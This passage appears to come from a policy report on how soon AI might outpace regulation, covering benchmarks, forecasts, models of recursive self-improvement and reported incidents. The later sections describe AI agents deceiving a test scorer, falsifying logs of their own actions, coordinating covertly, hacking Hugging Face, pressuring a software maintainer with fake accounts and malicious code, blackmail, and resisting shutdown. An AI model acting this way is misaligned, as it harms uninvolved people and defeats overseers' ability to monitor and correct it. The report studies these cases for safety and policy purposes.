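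Then the scores rose very quickly. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With an adapter from the developer, it can also keep its earlier reasoning.

| System | Standard setup | With developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Below 1% | – |
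| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, late 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In March, a sceptic could reasonably have argued that strict rules could wait until AI acquired the basic human ability to deal with unfamiliar situations. Six months later, that reason for waiting had largely gone. A weakness in today's models is therefore poor evidence of how much time remains.

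The high scores do not prove that AI has become general either. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the remaining gap between AI and humans as "a moving target", and the foundation plans a new test for early 2027 on inventing new ideas. It explains the unevenness by saying that models reason well in fields where they have enough knowledge and a computer can check the answer exactly, as in programming. If that is right, AI research may be among the first kinds of expert work that AI takes over, because much of it consists of programming with measurable results. A rule that applied only once AI was good at everything could miss a system that was already good enough at building other AI to be dangerous.

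The test also showed how much a model's apparent stage depends on the software around it. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, reported that it had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100% by building a more elaborate agent system around the model, which itself did not need to change. An examiner might therefore place a model well below a threshold, and a customer might raise it above that threshold a month later with better software. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the complete system, including its tools, although they concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on what its developers have built around it. A regulator would have to test with the best available software, and test again when that software improves.

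### When the later stages might arrive

Forecasts for the later stages differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the largest recent survey. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, when AGI would arrive. It used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

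| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2050, if it comes this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes this century |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
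| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The experts' estimates vary widely. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 about 20%. Patel expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away until AI's rapid advances in mathematics changed his mind. Erdil, whose median estimate was 2040, still saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

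Different definitions account for some of the spread. The institute's AGI must be on sale at a limited price, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist entirely inside one company. But most of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Lifland and colleagues expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI about twenty years sooner than the panel expects AGI, even though it must beat the very best experts and not just 90% of professionals.

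Both sides have reasons to be modest. The AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported little change.

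Less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because of a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The report estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up came from AI. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of so large an effect from AI by November at less than 4%. The authors warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

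The expert panel has underestimated AI in at least one case. METR also measures the longest software tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI system can complete at least 80% of the time. The panel's median forecast for the best system at the end of 2026 was about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

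Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same tendency more widely. He compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He said his own forecasts were also too slow. This is a good reason to expect faster progress over the next year or two than the panel does. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because whatever might delay AGI for decades may not have begun to slow progress yet.

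This range matters for the timing of regulation because part of it falls within the time it takes to pass a law. If the United States began work now on a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act, it would start to apply in early 2031. That would be too late if Patel's forecast is right, and several years too late if the AI Futures Project's is. If the panel's median is right, legislators would have almost two decades to spare. A government that cannot tell which forecast is right should not make its rules depend on a date.

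### A line that can be measured in advance

The alternative is to make the rules depend on which stage AI has reached, but then someone has to be able to tell when the next stage is near. Benchmark scores can rise too suddenly to give much warning. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored poorly on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 at the end of July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Under a law triggered by a score of 50%, officials would have had about five weeks' notice.

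The line also has to be based on the danger itself. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system's abilities do not reveal its propensities, or what it will tend to do with those abilities. They recommend that developers not see the test questions beforehand and that an independent party audit the results. OpenAI's reported levels include neither safeguard.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can yet judge reliably whether a model is too dangerous to train or use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects disputed judgement calls to be unavoidable and would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Dario Amodei, whose essay Lifland was answering, thinks AI self-improvement is a broad spectrum, though people talk about it as if it either happens or does not. It ranges from writing code that filters data to building a successor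 with no human involved, so any line across it will be partly arbitrary.

One advantage of a spectrum is that regulators can watch a company move along it. Anthropic has published figures on how far it has automated various research tasks, and Lifland and colleagues extended the trend to estimate that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in late 2027. Their estimate may be wrong, but an inspector could check every month what share of research AI does by itself, long before that share reached 100%. The companies hold almost all of this information, so a government would first need a legal right to see it.

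## How AI that improves AI could shorten the time available

### Good's argument and the growth model

In 1965, I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work would also be better at designing its successors. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. If Good was right, AI could go from controllable to uncontrollable in much less time than a legislature needs to write a law.

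In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that AI capable of improving AI would "unquestionably" lead to accelerating progress. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may depend on something AI cannot supply, so a company could hand all its research to machines and still see progress slow.

Economists have a simple model for weighing these effects. Let *S* be the level of a company's AI software, meaning how much it can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If *S* doubles, the company can run twice as many copies of a given model, or train an equally good one with half the compute. Let *R* be the research effort. The proportional growth rate of *S* is then

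*k* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β).

The constant *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, for example because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a β of 0.5, software that is four times better improves half as fast, unless research effort rises.

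While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more or better researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate then becomes proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort or *r*. Each improvement speeds up the next one if *r* is above 1, and progress gradually slows if it is below 1.

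Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.75. Each doubling of *S* then takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes ten months and the tenth about two and a half months. Infinitely many doublings would take about 6.3 years in total, so the formula predicts infinitely good software by then. That is impossible because chips have limited capabilities, so the formula must stop applying sooner, but progress could become extremely fast before it does.

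If λ is only 0.35, each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes two and a half years. AI still does all the research and the software keeps improving, but there is no explosion.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The available estimates of *r* come from past AI research, which was done by people. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares research inputs with progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which suggests an explosion. However, the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill call their measures of inputs and outputs very imperfect. They measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out contributors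 from neighbouring fields.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to work out how fast AI might progress. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging over the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Better software alone currently halves the compute needed to train a given model about every four and a half months. If AI did all the research from that starting pace and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so AI would advance as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

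Chan and colleagues explain why the true returns might be lower. Companies were buying far more chips throughout the period the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute. The true returns could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and a more capable AI may find ideas that no number of mediocre researchers would.

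Two of the co-authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had made an earlier estimate. Cunningham and colleagues say it agrees with other work that software progress does not accelerate while research effort stays fixed, so any explosion has to come from AI adding to that effort. Davidson's research group, Forethought, also published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. One reader objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

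This criticism applies less to Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data. But as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, all these calculations use models that economists have tested on industries that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether such models still work when research effort multiplies within months.

### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. Better algorithms make models more capable, which the economists measure in points on an index from the research group Epoch AI. More capable models make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only if an improvement leads to a larger one through this loop.

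By their figures, tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about seven points to the index. Companies have recently tripled that efficiency about once a year, but have also roughly tripled their research inputs each year to do so. For AI to replace that growth in inputs, each point gained on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would less than double research productivity. They concluded in September 2026 that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain per point had been rising and might soon be large enough for it to do so.

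The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected is that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure, the same formula lowers the required gain to about 7%, which AI would already exceed. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the requirement. They quote an OpenAI announcement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour.

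### What could slow it down

**Compute for experiments.** Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and this takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Automation would add researchers without adding chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that if an AI as good as a human expert cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, who would all need compute to test their ideas.

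Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers can replace compute, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking more, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. The second accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as AI systems grow. It finds that researchers can hardly replace compute at all, so AI labour alone may not be enough for explosive progress. Whitfill and Wu had little data on either compute or wages and could not say which model is right.

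More efficient algorithms do not automatically solve this problem. They make each experiment cheaper, but they also let the company train a larger frontier model for the same money, and the experiments may have to grow with it. The best solution would be small experiments that reliably predict large-scale results. Researchers can already make some such predictions, and AI might improve them. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives some support to the pessimistic model when he writes that important advances in algorithms tend to go together with access to compute. Even so, he strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

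**Tasks that resist automation.** If AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts limit the overall speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The research as a whole then goes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work.

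*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth model in which research consists of many interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. Making AI cheaper to run provides more labour for the tasks it can already do, while making it more capable reduces the share of tasks that need people. A company with a million AI programmers would therefore gain little from a second million if its human staff still had to choose every experiment. Chan and colleagues report a theoretical result by Davidson and others that automation could overcome such limits if it advanced fast enough in both software and hardware. However, they found no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much this matters.

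Some acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts, only one of which AI knows how to improve. If each part accounts for half the cost, eliminating the cost of the part AI can improve would make training only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part.

The largest training runs can take three months or more, which limits developers to about four new generations of models a year, however quickly AI systems do the research. But companies can keep improving an existing model through post-training, and better algorithms can shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. Long training runs also have a disadvantage for regulators, because a company could put months of discoveries into one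 model, so that progress would come in fewer but larger jumps.

**Data from the real world.** AI researchers can test a new algorithm on a computer and quickly see whether it works, while biologists may have to wait for laboratory results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an explosion could make AI far better at mathematics, coding and improving algorithms but not at most other work. The effects on the wider economy might be small at first, which would give society more time to adapt to some changes. But hacking is also computer work with quick feedback, so the dangerous abilities would not necessarily come last.

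### How far AI has taken over the research

One sign of how much AI can do without help is the length of the software tasks it can complete. The expert panel's forecast counted tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, but METR's (2026) main figure uses a 50% success rate, so its task lengths are greater. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

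Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* lists the results for the company's own models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, about the most METR could measure with its tasks.

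Before 2024, the length of tasks AI could complete grew roughly threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year, but predicted that the rate would fall again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of compute spending. If the faster trend continues, Chan and colleagues expect AI to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. They call this extrapolation tentative, and METR still has few tasks long enough to check it.

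The length of a task shows what AI can do alone, which is different from how much faster a company's research goes. The same is true of code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. It does not follow that research went five times faster. Someone still has to decide what to build and check the result, and Anthropic found that reviewing all the new code had itself become a bottleneck. The measured speed-up gets smaller the closer one comes to research progress itself:

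| What someone measured | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | 8 times |
| Output with AI compared to without it, as estimated by Anthropic's research staff, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Productivity gain reported by technical workers in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic's overall rate of progress compared with the past, as estimated by METR, late 2026 | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

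Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold gain its staff estimated, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, and Cunningham and colleagues list one among the missing data. For now, METR's estimate of a doubling is the most relevant, because it concerns the rate of progress and comes from outside the company. Even a doubling, if it lasts, would compress two years of development into one.

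Some tests compare AI with human researchers. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

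Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic argues that research rarely needs brilliant ideas and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research considerably before it has good judgement, although the people directing it would still limit the pace.

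OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. By mid-August, OpenAI's research department was using 3.1 working days of agent labour for every day of human labour. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures do.

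Company leaders describe the effect more strongly. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. Sceptics suspect a commercial motive. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had called for the option of a pause days after filing to sell shares to the public. It also quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who said the big companies were jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The suspicion is reasonable for figures that a company collects about itself, but it does not explain why METR also found faster progress.

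### How much warning there would be

The growth model can roughly estimate the time available once AI does all the research. The table shows how long the software level would take to double nine times, to about 500 times its starting level. At today's pace, that would take three years and four months. Nobody knows whether such an improvement would make AI uncontrollable, so the figures only show how sensitive the timing is.

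The middle column starts from the current doubling time of four and a half months. The right-hand column starts from a doubling time of one month, in case a sudden supply of AI researchers immediately makes research much faster.

| Assumption about returns | First doubling takes 4.5 months | First doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' average (λ − β = 0.39) | 17 months | 4 months |
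| Weaker acceleration (λ − β = 0.25) | 22 months | 5 months |
| Constant pace (λ = β) | 41 months | 9 months |
| Progress slows down (λ − β = −0.15) | 64 months | 14 months |

If legislators began work on the day AI took over the research, a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act (51 months) would arrive in time only in the slowest case in the table. A law that took as long as California's Senate Bill 53 (about a year) would arrive in time in every case in the middle column, but in only one case in the right column.

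The right-hand column also shows that progress could be dangerously fast without an explosion. If research started fast enough, all nine doublings could be over in 14 months even if each took longer than the last. For a legislature, the initial jump in speed could therefore matter as much as whether λ exceeds β, which is the focus of much of the debate. A severe shortage of compute for experiments would make that jump much smaller, so better data on this constraint would be especially valuable.

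Officials would get some warning before AI took over research and development completely. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of this work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Governments may have years to watch this share rise if the remaining work is much harder to automate, but little more than one year if it is not.

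Once the research was fully automated, early signs of acceleration would be easy to miss. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the first three doublings would take ten and a half months, only three months less than at today's pace. The next six would take less than seven months. A government that waited for three doublings to confirm that progress was accelerating would have used up most of the time it had to act.

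## What evidence there is that AI systems escape control

How much time governments have matters only if AI systems would escape people's control. Until 2026, most of the evidence that they would came from laboratory experiments. That summer, AI agents from several companies attacked real computers and people, although nobody had told them to.

Whether such an attack is a loss of control depends on whether the system pursued a goal its developers did not intend, whether it resisted correction, and whether people could still stop it.

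### Laboratory experiments before the incidents

In 2025, Anthropic gave models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company, and many of them sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. The same year, the nonprofit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These models resisted correction, but in situations researchers had designed to provoke resistance, and no real person stood to lose anything.

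Testers had four later models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and confirmed no case of a model sabotaging safety research. But Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes case studies from 2026 in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for AI monitoring.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

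In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Each agent had to use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. By mistake, some of their tasks were impossible.

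The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and began using the store as a message board. In five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

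Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. As far as METR understands, they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to deceive the scorer. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. "Recruiters" persuaded agents that were running out of time to try experiments that could ruin their own results but would teach the group.

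The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon the agents were running their own programs on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but thought it would help their peers.

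In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's first, simpler explanation, that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR considers this a minor motive, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the same day as METR. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists what the company had still not disclosed.

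Some of OpenAI's disclosures suggest that the problem lasted longer than the attack on Hugging Face. At the Black Hat security conference, the company said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after the attack had ended. It also told METR that a model had first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, two weeks before the attack.

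The agents were plainly pursuing something their developers did not intend, although it grew out of a goal OpenAI had given them, to pass the test. It is less clear that they resisted correction. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% tested this on a small scale by making the record show a different command or result from the real one. In every case METR saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

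People could still stop the attack, but the agents had been coordinating for almost five days by the time it ended. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face, the victim, cut off the rest on 13 July. The economic damage was minimal. On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, the attack was a deviation, not a loss of control in either of the more serious senses.

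OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigation covered and could remove confidential details, and the investigators could not run the unreleased model themselves. Their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which a regulator would want to know.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

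The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what attackers could do with frontier models. In July 2026 it asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their safeguards against hacking.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a review of 122 runs then found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

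In the worst run, Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes go into the software. It submitted a change containing malicious code, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer did not accept the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

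In this incident, AISI had set the model's goal, and only the means were unauthorised. People could stop the model, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But AISI discovered it by monitoring network traffic, after the model had already contacted real people.

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". If the model had only mistaken real people for simulated ones, clearer information should have prevented the attack.

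### What happened when researchers replayed the incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). An agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the summary it had just before it submitted the malicious code, this time with a simulated internet. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

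When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, with about four additions, it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would hurt a real person. When they let it continue its task instead, it attacked anyway, including in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. After they inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 therefore had the relevant facts. An explicit order usually stopped it, but 12% is a high failure rate for an order not to attack someone. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in normal use such an order would often come from the developer or user, not from the model's own summary, and the model might then follow it more reliably.

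The researchers also examined the model's reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. For example, Mythos 5 cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such assistants. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

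To find out whether other models behave similarly, researchers ran eight of them through 100 simulated hacking tests. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
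| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well attack. OpenAI's models did attack more often with each generation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this in September, after testing Astra before its public release. However, Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might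 behave differently on the real internet.

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but the newer ones also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Cohen predicted in 2024 that agents would recognise tests and behave well until their release. Regulators would see results like these if he was right, but the results do not prove that he was.

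Even taken at face value, a score of zero is less reassuring for a large group of agents than for a single one. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a group the size of the one on OpenAI's message board would include about a dozen attackers. On that board, one agent's discovery was enough to set hundreds of others to work.

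### Warnings of worse to come

Amodei gives the Hugging Face incident and the faster pace of AI research as his two reasons to slow AI development. He writes that the agents in the incident behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and that an equally misaligned but more capable group could have caused catastrophic damage. Writing in September 2026, he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

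The estimate makes a claim about what AI will be able to do and assumes that its tendencies will not improve. That assumption is doubtful for Anthropic's own models if their lower attack rates are genuine, but OpenAI's models give it some support. METR found that together the agents reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. But they never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the days METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. Taking over the whole internet would be far harder, and its defenders would be trying to stop them.

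Several AI companies have had this problem. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies before the Hugging Face report. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite attacks on real targets by models from Meta and Google. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Amodei therefore wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, for example by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

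### Ordinary security failures

Others see these events mainly as failures of computer security under unusual conditions. Companies do not normally give a model an impossible task and internet access with its hacking safeguards turned off. AISI said that "to some degree, our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". The Record reported that AISI also asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

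Cyber Daily reported that AISI's main mistakes were setting tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods, and not telling the models to avoid manipulating people. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told. In Anthropic's four cases, the company that built the tests had accidentally connected Claude to the internet while telling it that it had no access.

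People can fix such mistakes without slowing AI development. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Some evidence also suggests that serious incidents are rare. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work and found no others as severe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. But the company is judging its own products, and it acknowledges that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Its first,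 smaller search had also missed the transcripts containing the fourth case.

Poor security gave the agents the opportunity to attack, but it does not explain why they took it. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reported that in some of AISI's runs, an agent went straight for the harmful method even though it had instructions for the intended one. An impossible task therefore cannot be the whole explanation. AISI saw no clear indication that models would do the same outside tests, but it warned that such behaviour could become more common as models grow more capable and accessible.

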